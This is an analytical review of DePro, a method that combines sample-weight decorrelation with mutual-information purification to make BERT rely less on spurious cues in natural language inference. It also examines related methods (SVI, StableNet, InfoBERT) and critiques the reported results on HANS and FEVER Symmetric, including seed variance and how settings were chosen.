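Suppose the data contain several pairs of variables like the one in the table, and the pairs are independent of one another. Making the variables in every pair independent multiplies the effective sample size by 0.36 for each pair. For MNLI's 392,702 examples, the effective sample size would fall to about 2,400 with five pairs and about 14 with ten.

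Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, try to reduce this loss by leaving the relevant variables correlated with each other. Their method, SVI, starts with DWR's weights, then trains a model on the weighted data with a gate on each variable that can shut that variable off. A penalty on open gates favors using few variables. For each variable $j$, training produces a number $\mu_j$ between 0 and 1, which SVI treats as the probability that the variable is relevant.

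SVI then learns new weights, but first multiplies the covariance of each pair by

$$A_{jk} = 1 - \mu_j\mu_k.$$

If both variables have a $\mu$ of 0.9, the factor is 0.19, and their squared covariance counts about 4% as much as in DWR. If one has a $\mu$ of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the factor is 0.91, and the squared covariance counts 83% as much. After several rounds, SVI keeps the variables with a high $\mu$ and trains a new model on them alone.

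The gates also make exact independence less important. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sparsity penalty can remove irrelevant variables that are still weakly correlated with the relevant ones.

The weak point is the estimates of relevance, which come from a model that may itself rely on a spurious correlation. If an irrelevant variable gets a $\mu$ of 0.9 in an early round, SVI will do little in the next round to separate it from the relevant variables. Yu and colleagues say the procedure's convergence is hard to analyze theoretically, so they study it experimentally. The repeated version also handles only linear covariance. To use it with BERT, researchers would have to estimate which of the 768 features are relevant while fine-tuning keeps changing them.

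### A weight that enters twice

The formula that Zhang and colleagues print for the weighted covariance does not match the one in DWR. Dou and colleagues print the same version. For one cosine $u$ of feature $A$ and one cosine $v$ of feature $B$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i \big(w_i u(A_i) - \overline{wu}\big)\big(w_i v(B_i) - \overline{wv}\big),$$

where $\overline{wu}$ and $\overline{wv}$ are the averages of the weighted values. Each product $u(A_i)\,v(B_i)$ therefore carries the squared weight $w_i^2$. In DWR's formula, the weight enters each product once, which gives the covariance of $u$ and $v$ in the weighted data. The printed formula instead gives the ordinary covariance of $wu$ and $wv$.

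The difference matters in the table of 100 examples. The next table applies both formulas directly to the values $-1$ and $1$, without cosines.

| Weights (agree, disagree) | Weighted agreement | Effective sample size | Covariance, weight once | Covariance, weight squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 90% | 100 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.833, 2.5 | 75% | 80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.556, 5 | 50% | 36 | 0 | −2.24 |

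The printed formula gives zero at a ratio of 3 to 1, where the variables still agree in 75% of the weighted data. It gives −2.24 when the variables are independent. Training minimizes the square of this value, so independence would produce a much higher loss than equal weights.

The cosines don't fix this. A cosine usually has a nonzero average, so $wu$ and $wv$ vary together just because both contain $w$, and this adds a penalty for uneven weights. Averaged over the random cosines, the printed statistic is lowest at a ratio of about 2.7 to 1, which leaves 77% agreement. (This assumes one weight for all the agreeing examples and another for the rest.)

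The published experiments may not have used this formula. StableNet's appendix has an obvious misprint in another equation, where the saved features appear in place of the saved weights, so the covariance formula could also be a mistake. But Liu and colleagues also multiply their vectors by the sample weight before computing HSIC, so putting the weight into both variables may be deliberate. The front page of the official StableNet code repository doesn't give the covariance formula. If the experiments used the squared weight, they tested a milder reweighting that doesn't aim at independence.

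### Thirty-two weights for 294,528 pairs

Even with the correct formula, a batch of 32 is too small to make BERT's features independent. With four cosines per feature, each pair of features has 16 covariances, or 4.7 million across all pairs. The batch has only 32 weights, and only 31 of them can vary freely if their total is fixed.

Weights on 32 examples can't bring every covariance among 768 features to zero while all the features still vary. If they could, the examples would have to spread out in 768 dimensions, but 32 examples span at most 31. Most of the features would have to stop varying, and the simplest way to do this is to put all the weight on a single example, which reduces the effective sample size to 1. Counting constraints isn't enough to prove that a solution with varying features is impossible, since many of the covariances are related.

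Something has to keep the weights from collapsing onto a single example. DWR limits the mean squared weight. Zhang and colleagues say that StableNet needs a "weight decay" term with a strength of 0.3, which probably applies to the sample weights because the network's own weight decay is at most 0.001. The printed covariance formula would also prevent a collapse, because putting all the weight on one of 32 examples gives $32\,u(A)\,v(B)$ for that example, which is usually far from zero. In practice, the learned weights are therefore a compromise between reducing dependence and keeping the weights even.

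Small batches also contain few counterexamples. With batches of 32, an MNLI pair with complete word overlap appears about once in five batches, and one of the 261 exceptions that are not entailments appears about once in 47. When a batch has no exception to give more weight, the program can reduce the dependence between overlap and the features that go with entailment only by making one of them vary less. It can do this by lowering the weight of the overlapping pair, for example, which is ordinary down-weighting. Pairs with partial overlap are more common and may give the program more useful examples to reweight.

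StableNet's saved features are meant to give each batch information about the rest of the data. But the program doesn't store old examples unchanged. It blends each saved row with the row in the same position in the current batch:

$$Z_{\text{saved}} \leftarrow \alpha Z_{\text{saved}} + (1-\alpha) Z_{\text{current}}.$$

The sample weights follow the same rule. A higher $\alpha$ gives a longer memory, and StableNet uses a different $\alpha$ for each of its $k$ saved sets.

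Each saved row is an average over unrelated examples. Averaging preserves the linear correlation between two features but hides much of their nonlinear dependence. In the earlier example of $A$ and $B = A^2$, the average of many values of $A$ is almost independent of the average of the matching values of $B$. Averaging also reduces the variance, to about 5% of the original if $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the features themselves don't change. Over such a narrow range, the statistic mostly measures linear correlation.

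The saved features still helped in StableNet's experiments on NICO, a set of photographs in which each of 19 categories appears in ten contexts, such as "on grass" or "running". They mainly made the results more stable. Without them, the results varied noticeably, and as Zhang and colleagues saved more features, accuracy rose slightly and the variance fell considerably.

### StableNet's results on images

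Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on several image datasets. PACS has seven categories in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four photo collections. In both, a model trains on three of the four sources and is tested on the remaining one. In the "unbalanced" setting, one source supplies five times as many training images as each of the other two, while in the "classic" setting the sources are about the same size. The NICO test also uses unbalanced contexts, which differ between categories.

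MNIST-M, a set of handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, is the most direct test of spurious correlations. In its hardest version, 95% of the training images of each digit have backgrounds cropped from a single picture, and in the test data that picture appears behind a different digit.

The table gives accuracies in percent. The plain network is ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, except on MNIST-M, where it is a small four-layer network.

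| Test | Plain network | Best rival | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, unbalanced | 72.93 | 76.06 | 79.66 |
| VLCS, unbalanced | 61.54 | 64.54 | 67.99 |
| PACS, classic | 79.90 | 85.15 | 84.69 |
| VLCS, classic | 72.48 | 76.18 | 77.65 |
| NICO, unbalanced | 51.71 | 57.59 | 59.76 |
| MNIST-M, 95% shared background | 66.11 | 71.39 | 75.46 |

StableNet improves on the plain network in every row and beats all the other methods except on classic PACS. But the unbalanced PACS and VLCS tests provide little evidence about whether it removes a known spurious correlation. Each category makes up the same share of every source, so a picture's style doesn't predict its label. Those tests mainly measure how well a model handles a new style.

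On MNIST-M, StableNet removes only part of the reliance on the background. With random backgrounds, the plain network gets 96.93% and StableNet 97.35%. The planted correlation lowers the plain network's accuracy by 30.8 points and StableNet's by 21.9, so StableNet avoids a bit less than a third of the loss. MNIST-M is also an easy case in one respect, because the small network has only 16 features in its last layer before the classifier. That gives 120 pairs of features to decorrelate, compared with 294,528 for BERT.

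The cosines contribute to these gains, since StableNet did worse on NICO without them. Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of computation, from measuring dependence on only a random subset of the features, such as 30%, to using ten times as many mapped values as original features.

The gains may also depend on tuning. According to the *StableNet* repository, several settings can affect performance, their best values vary with the task, software, hardware and random seed, and using the code elsewhere may give different results. The repository lists accuracies for ten released models on PACS and VLCS. All ten are 0.1 to 2 points higher than the corresponding averages in the paper, so they are probably among the better runs.

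## How does mutual information select and keep the relevant features?

Sample weights can make an irrelevant feature useless to the classifier, but they don't remove it from the sentence vector $z$, and DePro's small batches leave some dependence between features. Dou and colleagues argue that the remaining irrelevant features may still interfere with the model's predictions, so they add a second step, purification, which selects the tokens that seem useful for predicting the label and trains $z$ to have higher mutual information with them.

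### Measuring shared information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, give the standard definition:

$$I(X;Y) = E\left[\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that two values occur together, divided by what that probability would be if the variables were independent. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Mutual information is zero only when the variables are independent, so it detects any form of dependence. For $A$ and $B = A^2$ from the earlier example, the covariance is zero but the mutual information is 0.64 nats.

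In the earlier set of 100 examples, the two agreeing combinations each make up 45% of the data and the two disagreeing ones each make up 5%. Under independence, each of the four would make up 25%. The mutual information is therefore $0.9\ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1\ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.37$ nats, out of a possible 0.69, and decorrelation weights reduce it to zero.

High mutual information with the label doesn't show that a variable is relevant. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) illustrates this with two binary variables. The first influences the label, and the label influences the second. Each variable matches the label 90% of the time and shares 0.37 nats with it, so a method that selects variables for high mutual information could choose either. Negation words in SNLI resemble the second variable because they are also an effect of the label.

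DePro selects tokens by their gradients and uses mutual information only to keep the selected tokens in $z$. It doesn't measure mutual information with the label.

### The purification step

For each training example, DePro does the following.

1. **Compute gradients.** DePro computes the gradient of the example's loss with respect to each token's embedding, $t_j$, which is its vector before BERT's first layer. The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in that vector.
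2. **Rank the tokens.** It reduces each gradient to its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and sorts the tokens by this number.
3. **Drop the lowest.** The best results came from dropping 30% of the tokens for HANS and FEVER Symmetric v1, and 40% for v2. Dou and colleagues expect these to be mostly stopwords (very common words such as "the") and punctuation.
4. **Raise the mutual information.** Training increases an estimate $\hat I$ of the mutual information between $z$ and each of the $M$ remaining token embeddings.

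The full training loss is

$$\sum_i\Big(w_i L_i - \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat I(t_{ij}; z_i)\Big),$$

where $L_i$ is the cross-entropy loss of example $i$, $w_i$ is its sample weight and $\alpha$ is 0.0001. The sample weight multiplies only the first term. Purification therefore treats every example equally, including those that decorrelation has down-weighted.

The earlier pair, "The museum opens every day except Monday" and "The museum never opens at weekends", has 13 words in total, and dropping 30% leaves nine. If the model relies heavily on "never", that word will probably have one of the largest gradients and be kept.

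### InfoNCE

Computing mutual information exactly would require the full distribution of 768-dimensional vectors. DePro instead uses InfoNCE, a lower bound that turns the problem into a matching game. For a token embedding $t_i$, the program lines up $K$ sentence vectors, one from the same example and the rest from others. A small network, the critic $g$, scores each pairing:

$$\hat I = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{g(t_i,z_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{g(t_i,z_j)}}.$$

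The pair $(t_i, z_i)$ is the positive and the other pairs are negatives. Training adjusts the critic and BERT together so that the positive gets the highest score. If the softmax of the scores gives the positive a probability $q$, that token contributes $\ln K + \ln q$ to the estimate, where $K$ is the number of candidates. With $K = 32$, guessing gives $q = 1/32$ and an estimate of zero, while $q = 0.5$ gives 2.77 nats. Since $q$ can't exceed 1, the estimate can't exceed $\ln 32 = 3.47$ nats.

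*A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) points out that raising this ceiling requires a larger batch. Doubling the ceiling from 3.47 to 6.93 nats would require 1,024 candidates instead of 32.

The figure of 3.47 applies if DePro takes its negatives from the other examples in its batch of 32, as is usual. Dou and colleagues don't say where the negatives come from. DePro could instead use the dropped tokens, as the method that inspired it does. In a 40-token input with 12 dropped tokens, each remaining token would then have those 12 as negatives, and the ceiling would be $\ln 13 = 2.56$ nats.

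That choice would also let the critic score well without using $z$, by learning that nouns are usually kept and commas are usually removed. InfoNCE is a valid lower bound only if the negatives follow the same overall distribution as the positives, so a high estimate would no longer show that $z$ contains anything about the remaining tokens.

With either choice, purification has a small weight in the loss. If an input has 30 tokens and 21 remain, this term contributes at most $21 \times 3.47 \times 0.0001 = 0.007$. The cross-entropy loss falls by about the same amount when the probability of the correct label rises from 0.900 to 0.907. The term could still matter late in training, when the cross-entropy loss on most examples is close to zero. In Dou and colleagues' tests, adding purification to decorrelation raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points, depending on the challenge set.

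### From InfoBERT to DePro

The selection and the information term come from *InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which was designed to protect models from adversarial word substitutions. In one example, changing "Two dogs play" to "Two dogs gaming" makes BERT switch from entailment to neutral. Such attacks replace the words to which a model is most sensitive, so *InfoBERT* is meant to make $z$ depend less on them.

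They also rank tokens by gradient length, but remove both ends of the ranking. For natural language inference, they keep the tokens between the 50th and 90th percentiles. They consider the bottom half uninformative and the top tenth "nonrobust", meaning that replacing one of those tokens could easily change the prediction. They call the tokens they keep anchored local features and raise their mutual information with $z$.

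DePro keeps the top tenth of features by sensitivity. If a model relies on a word such as "never", InfoBERT would tend to exclude the word because the model is so sensitive to it, while DePro would count it as useful for the same reason. InfoBERT's upper cutoff isn't clearly better, because a model that does the task properly is also sensitive to the words that decide the label. But the cutoff gave InfoBERT some protection against dominant cues, and DePro has to get that protection from decorrelation.

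DePro also leaves out InfoBERT's information bottleneck, which penalizes the information that token embeddings carry about the words. The bottleneck limits what the model can pass on, whereas the anchored term only rewards it for passing on more about certain tokens.

Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together on Adversarial NLI, a dataset written to fool BERT and RoBERTa. The larger version of BERT scored 26.5% after ordinary training, 27.7% with the bottleneck alone, 28.0% with the anchored term alone and 29.2% with both. The anchored term alone added only 1.5 points, and every score is below the 33% expected from guessing. The gain also doesn't show that the term makes a model rely less on cues, because word substitutions and spurious correlations are different problems.

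### Does purification remove anything?

Dou and colleagues write that maximizing mutual information retains the useful tokens and compresses the useless ones. But when the negatives come from other examples, the loss does not penalize $z$ for containing information about the dropped tokens. That information would be squeezed out only if $z$ were too small to hold both kinds, and 768 numbers are plenty for a pair of sentences.

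There may also be no information to add. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformer language models turn different texts into different internal representations, and reports no exceptions in billions of tests on six models. This result may not carry over to the CLS vector of a fine-tuned BERT. If it does, $z$ already determines every token in the input, so the true mutual information between $z$ and each token, including the dropped ones, is at its maximum before purification starts.

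Training on InfoNCE can still change $z$ in useful ways, as Tschannen and colleagues showed with handwritten digits. They used networks that are invertible by design, so training could not change the true mutual information between the representations of an image's top and bottom halves. Training on InfoNCE nevertheless made it easier for a linear classifier to read the digit from the top half's representation. When they then trained an invertible network to make the digits hard to read, the classifier did worse than on raw pixels, although the mutual information was still at its maximum. Simple critics also led to better representations than more powerful critics that gave tighter bounds.

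Purification may make the selected tokens easier for a simple classifier or critic to read from $z$, which could help the classifier even if $z$ gains or loses no information. This is a more plausible explanation of any benefit than the one Dou and colleagues give.

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, reach a similar conclusion from the other direction. They prove that InfoNCE falls short of the true value even below its ceiling. If the true mutual information is $I$ nats, the estimate is at most

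$$I - \ln\left(\frac{e^{I}-1}{K}+1\right).$$

With 32 candidates and a true mutual information of 3.47 nats, InfoNCE's estimate can be no higher than 2.79 nats. Adding an extra class to the matching task, for the case where none of the candidates is the true match, corrected this. The estimates became much more accurate, but the learned representations worked no better on later tasks.

A different estimator wouldn't remove every limit. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that any lower bound that holds with high confidence for every distribution can grow only with the logarithm of the number of examples, so certifying twice as much information takes roughly the square of the sample size. This is a serious problem for measuring mutual information but a smaller one for DePro, which needs only a training signal. The ceiling still limits that signal, because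 once $z$ contains enough information about "museum" to distinguish its own example from 31 others, adding more barely increases the term.

### A large gradient shows use, not relevance

Purification also depends on whether the gradients select the right tokens. The circularity objection is that the gradients come from the model in training, so they can at best show which tokens that model uses. If the model relies on "not" to predict contradiction, the gradients will rank "not" as useful, and purification will make it easier to read from $z$.

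The best evidence for it comes from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021). They added artificial tokens to film reviews and online comments so that the tokens determined the label. In some datasets a single token determined the label, while in others a token mattered only when a second was present, or the order of two tokens decided the label. BERT models trained on this data scored nearly 100% on new examples made of random text and the planted tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the first group must have used the planted tokens.

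Bastings and colleagues then checked whether various methods ranked those tokens highest. The length of the gradient, which DePro uses, did so at least 99% of the time in seven of nine datasets, and 87% and 96% of the time in the other two. Multiplying the gradient by the token's embedding, another common method, succeeded only 29% to 59% of the time on BERT. Dou and colleagues therefore decide what to keep using one of the best methods for finding the cues that BERT relies on.

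The planted tokens predicted the label perfectly, unlike "not" in MNLI, and each result came from a single training run. But natural cues also get high scores. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) ranked the words in MNLI and FEVER by how strongly they are associated with a label and how often they occur with it. The top 5% were typically stopwords, negation words, punctuation and numbers. In 25% of MNLI examples and 11% of FEVER examples, one of these had the greatest influence of any word on a BERT-based model.

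Those figures contradict the assumption that stopwords and punctuation reliably get small gradients. They don't show that the model prefers such words, since these words are so common that a random choice would often pick one. The method also differed from DePro's in averaging gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, and in applying them to BERT's output instead of its embedding layer.

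DePro can also drop relevant tokens. In the HANS pair "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", the words "was" and "by" change who paid whom. A model that relies on word overlap may hardly respond to changes in these words, and DePro would then drop them. It can't drop the word-overlap cue, because overlap is a relation between the sentences and the overlapping words also carry the sentences' meaning.

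Gradients may not show which features a model uses. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs. The first group saw a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second saw it on half of each, and the third never saw it. Only the first group learned to use the watermark as a cue, yet five common attribution methods marked it as important in all three groups when it appeared in a test image. Whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3% of the variation in its importance score. The study used images and didn't test plain gradient length, so Bastings and colleagues' results are a better guide to BERT. But Bastings and colleagues tested only whether the tokens a model uses rank highest, and DePro's cutoff is near the bottom of the ranking.

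### Selection can add a correlation of its own

Choosing tokens can itself create a spurious correlation, even in clean data. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which one network selects part of a text and another predicts the label from that part alone. If the first network happens to select a full stop from positive reviews but not from negative ones, the second can learn that a full stop means "positive", even though full stops are equally common in both kinds of review.

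In one experiment on beer reviews, the selecting network learned only to pick about 10% of each review, without regard to the label. The predictor still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little evidence of the label. Memorization could explain much of the gap, because the first predictor didn't do well on new reviews.

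DePro is less exposed to this problem because its classifier always receives the whole text. But its token selection still depends on the label, because the gradient comes from the loss for the correct answer. With two labels, changing the correct answer would rescale all the gradients equally and leave the ranking unchanged, but with three, as in MNLI and FEVER, it can change the ranking. The set of selected tokens can therefore carry some information about the label that the text alone doesn't provide, and purification trains $z$ on that set.

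Other selection rules are designed to separate relevant tokens from cues. In *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) look for a selection such that, once it is known, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. If a system selected only "never" from the museum pair, the days of the week would still help to predict the label, so the selection would fail. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) uses a related test, which removes part of the text and measures how much the label's distribution changes given what remains.

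Neither rule is safe when the label causes the cue. In the example from *Invariant Rationalization*, the second variable still adds 0.15 nats of information about the label once the first is known, so Liu, Wang and colleagues' rule would favor selecting both. This problem disappears if the relevant evidence fully determines the label. DePro has no comparable check on the tokens it drops.

### Decorrelation first

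Dou and colleagues justify combining the two steps by arguing that purification works better on decorrelated features. This suggests a reply to the circularity objection. If decorrelation has already stopped the model from relying on "not", the word's gradient should be small, and the tokens with large gradients should be the relevant ones.

The reply is sound if decorrelation works well and early enough, but DePro runs both steps from the start of training. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues found that models learn cues within the first few iterations. The sample weights would have had little effect by then, so purification would begin by reinforcing those cues. The weights also cannot correct the ranking directly, because multiplying an example's loss by a weight scales all its gradients equally. They can affect the selection only by gradually changing the model. If decorrelation worked completely,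 the classifier would gain nothing from using the irrelevant features, and purification would be less necessary.

Researchers could test the reply by tracking the rank of known cue words during training in plain BERT, BERT with decorrelation alone and full DePro. In MNLI, "never" would be a good candidate, since Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 2.86 between it and contradiction. The most useful pairs would be those that contain "never" but are not labelled contradiction, because the cue suggests the wrong label. If decorrelation takes effect first, the word's rank on these pairs should fall well below its rank in plain BERT before purification has much effect. Planted tokens, as in Bastings and colleagues' experiments, would make the result easier to interpret.

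Two further comparisons would show whether the selection matters. One would keep a random 70% of the tokens instead of ranking them by gradient. If accuracy on the challenge sets stayed the same, the benefit would come from the InfoNCE term rather than from finding relevant tokens. The other would restore InfoBERT's upper cutoff. If that improved accuracy on FEVER Symmetric, where the cues are phrases such as "did not", it would suggest that some of the tokens DePro keeps are the cues it is meant to overcome.

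## How well does the combined method work on tests?

Dou and colleagues trained DePro on MNLI and FEVER and tested it on MNLI-hard, HANS and both versions of FEVER Symmetric. DePro beat plain BERT on all four challenge sets and lost about a point on each of the two ordinary test sets. Most of the gain over BERT is probably real, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that DePro beats the best earlier method on HANS.

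The experiments used BERT-base with batches of 32. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.00005 for BERT on MNLI and 0.00002 on FEVER. The sample weights had much higher learning rates, 0.01 on MNLI and 0.05 on FEVER. Each published score is an average over five random seeds, which determine the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

The table gives accuracies in percent for plain BERT, DePro and three of its strongest rivals.

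| Method | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric v1 | Symmetric v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 84.3 | 75.9 | 61.1 | 85.4 | 55.2 | 63.2 |
| DePro | 83.2 | 77.8 | 70.3 | 84.5 | 65.2 | 69.2 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3 | 77.3 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 60.5 | 66.2 |
| Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 77.6 | 67.9 | 85.3 | 57.9 | – |
| MoCaD | 82.3 | – | 70.7 | 87.1 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

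The MoCaD scores are those Xiong and colleagues report for product of experts with Dirichlet calibration. Utama and colleagues used a different bias model for each kind of cue, so the row for confidence regularization combines scores from several models.

Dou and colleagues designed DePro to keep the evidence that down-weighting suppresses, but this benefit doesn't show up in its in-distribution accuracy. On MNLI, confidence regularization keeps all of BERT's accuracy, and even the simple reweighting tested by Clark and colleagues lost less than DePro does. Those methods had an advantage, because their bias models received measures of word overlap, while DePro received no information about the cue. With an early-stopped bias model, which also doesn't need that information, confidence regularization still scores 84.3% on MNLI but only 67.1% on HANS.

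The HANS average also doesn't show how DePro's accuracy differs between entailed and non-entailed pairs. A score of 70.3% could mean roughly 95% on entailed pairs and 46% on non-entailed pairs, or 80% and 61%. In the second case, DePro would have lost much more of BERT's high accuracy on entailed pairs.

### What each step adds

Dou and colleagues also trained versions of DePro with one of the two steps left out. On HANS, decorrelation alone gained 7.6 points over plain BERT, purification alone gained 2.1, and the two together gained 9.2. Decorrelation accounts for most of this gain, but also for the loss of in-distribution accuracy. On its own, it lowers that accuracy by 1.7 to 1.8 points, and adding purification restores 0.6 to 0.9 points.

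The paper claims a "synergistic effect" between the steps, which should mean that combining them gains more than the sum of their separate gains. On all four challenge sets, the combination gains less than that sum. On HANS, the separate gains add up to 9.7 points, half a point more than the joint gain. In other words, purification added 2.1 points to plain BERT but only 1.6 to a decorrelated model, although the argument for combining the steps was that purification works better on decorrelated features. Half a point could easily be chance, so the results are compatible with the two effects simply adding up, but they don't support synergy.

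The February 2022 version of the paper, which Dou and colleagues posted seven months before the final one, also gives the spread between runs.

| Training | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purification alone | 84.7 ± 0.3 | 76.8 ± 0.5 | 63.2 ± 0.4 | 85.7 ± 0.6 | 57.4 ± 0.4 |
| Decorrelation alone | 82.7 ± 0.6 | 77.4 ± 0.4 | 68.5 ± 0.7 | 83.3 ± 1.1 | 58.6 ± 0.8 |
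| Both | 83.1 ± 0.4 | 77.9 ± 0.2 | 69.4 ± 0.3 | 84.8 ± 0.9 | 60.8 ± 0.5 |

Again, there is no synergy, since the joint gain equals the sum of the separate gains on FEVER Symmetric v1 and is smaller than that sum on MNLI-hard and HANS.

Between February and September, DePro's score on FEVER Symmetric v1 rose from 60.8% to 65.2%, while its accuracy on FEVER itself fell from 84.8% to 84.5%. The 4.4-point increase is almost nine times the reported spread, so something other than the random seeds must have changed, perhaps the settings or the data preparation. Nearly all of DePro's lead over confidence regularization on FEVER Symmetric v1 comes from that increase, since the lead was only 0.3 points in February.

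The purification-only model is also a useful baseline, since the MNLI-side scores for plain BERT probably come from another group's runs. It presumably shares DePro's code, and it differs from plain BERT only by a term with very little weight in the loss. Adding decorrelation to it raised accuracy on HANS from 63.2% to 70.3%, and this 7.1-point gain is the fairest estimate of what decorrelation contributes.

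### Replacing the random Fourier features

To test whether the choice of decorrelation method matters, Dou and colleagues replaced theirs with a β-VAE, a network that compresses each sentence vector into a slightly noisy code and learns to rebuild the vector from it. A penalty of strength β pushes the code's coordinates towards independent normal distributions.

| Decorrelation step | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric v2 |
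|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 82.7 | 67.3 | 83.6 | 65.9 |
| Random Fourier features | 83.2 | 70.3 | 84.5 | 69.2 |

The DePro paper attributes the β-VAE's lower scores to compression, which discards information. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *CausalAPM*, trained a β-VAE without purification that got 84.7% on MNLI, slightly above plain BERT, and 65.6% on HANS. This casts some doubt on the explanation, since compression evidently doesn't have to lower in-distribution accuracy. The two β-VAEs differ by two points on MNLI, so the setup matters a lot, and the DePro paper doesn't give its β-VAE's settings alongside the comparison. In both experiments, the β-VAE helped on HANS, but less than random Fourier features with sample weights.

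The paper's other evidence about the mechanism is that cross-covariance falls during DePro's training. This shows that the optimization reduces the quantity it targets, but covariance also falls if the features vary less from one example to the next. If the measurement includes the sample weights, it could fall without the features changing. A correlation, which divides out the variances, would have been more informative, as would a plot of HANS accuracy against the remaining dependence.

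### How much HANS scores vary between runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. Accuracy varied from 0% to 66% on the simplest non-entailed HANS pairs, in which the hypothesis only swaps the premise's subject and object, so that the lawyer visits the doctor instead of the other way round.

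HANS has six main categories of equal size, three with entailed pairs and three without. Accuracy was fairly stable in five categories but ranged from 5% to 55% in the sixth, which contains non-entailed pairs that rearrange the premise's words. A 50-point swing in one of the six categories moves the overall score by more than eight points, nearly as much as DePro gained.

One reason is that HANS comes from templates. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) points out that such datasets contain very similar examples, so a model tends to get whole groups of them right or wrong together. The thirty thousand pairs therefore give a much less precise score than the same number of independent pairs would.

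Here is what different groups got for plain BERT trained on MNLI:

| Experiment | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 61.2 ± 3.2 |
| Modarressi and colleagues | 62.9 ± 2.7 |
| *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) | 54.4 ± 2.6 |
| Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022), in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, with early stopping | 52.2 ± 1.0 |
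| The same experiment without early stopping | 64.8 ± 1.0 |

The spreads in the February version of the DePro paper are surprisingly small compared with these figures. DePro's accuracy varied by 0.3 points on HANS and 0.4 on MNLI. Other groups find far more variation on HANS than on MNLI, as Xiong and colleagues did for nearly every method they ran. Even if the learned weights stabilize training, they can't explain why purification alone, which is close to ordinary fine-tuning, varied by only 0.4 points on HANS. The final version gives no spreads, but Dou and colleagues write there that their results vary a lot with the seed.

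None of this undermines the finding that DePro does better than BERT on HANS. If both models had a standard deviation of three points across runs, the difference between their five-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. DePro's gain of 9.2 points is almost five times that.

But five fine-tuning seeds don't capture every source of random variation, because all of DePro's runs presumably started from the same pretrained BERT. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) repeated pretraining as well as fine-tuning and compared the predictions of pairs of models on non-entailed HANS examples. Two models agreed on 88% of these examples when they shared a pretraining run and on 82% when they didn't.

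### Settings chosen for each challenge set

In the table of baselines, the choice of when to stop training changed the HANS score by more than DePro's entire gain. Rajič and colleagues first stopped training when the loss on MNLI's mismatched data was lowest, which is a normal procedure, and got 52.2%. Without early stopping they got 64.8%, 12.6 points higher.

The researchers tested focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples that the model already gets right. At its best setting, with early stopping, it reached 59.5% on HANS. This was an apparent gain of seven points, but it was well below the score of plain BERT without early stopping. The researchers kept early stopping because the validation data gave them no reason to train longer, and only the HANS results showed that longer training helped.

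This matters for DePro because its best settings differ from one challenge set to the next. Dou and colleagues tried six sizes for the random Fourier map and nine values for the share of tokens that purification keeps. They show how accuracy changes when one setting varies and the other stays at its best value. The best values of both settings differ between the two versions of FEVER Symmetric.

They report holding back 10% of the training data for picking settings. They also write that "extensive experiments" established which map size gives the best performance on each challenge set. These statements are hard to reconcile for FEVER. Both versions of FEVER Symmetric are used to test models trained on the same data, so results on the held-back part can support only one choice of setting. At least one of the two FEVER settings must have been chosen another way.

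The setting may have been chosen using the 708 pairs that version 2 reserves for tuning, which would be legitimate, or using the test scores themselves. If the test scores were used, DePro's two FEVER Symmetric scores also come from two different models, and the table gives only one in-distribution accuracy for both.

The best settings differ between the two versions, which is odd because both test for the same kind of cue. The difference may be due to chance, since a test set of about 700 pairs has a sampling error of roughly 1.8 points at an accuracy of 65%, before counting any variation between seeds. Dou and colleagues suggest instead that a large enough map removes the dependence easily and a still larger one only adds unwanted side effects, but this would apply equally to both versions.

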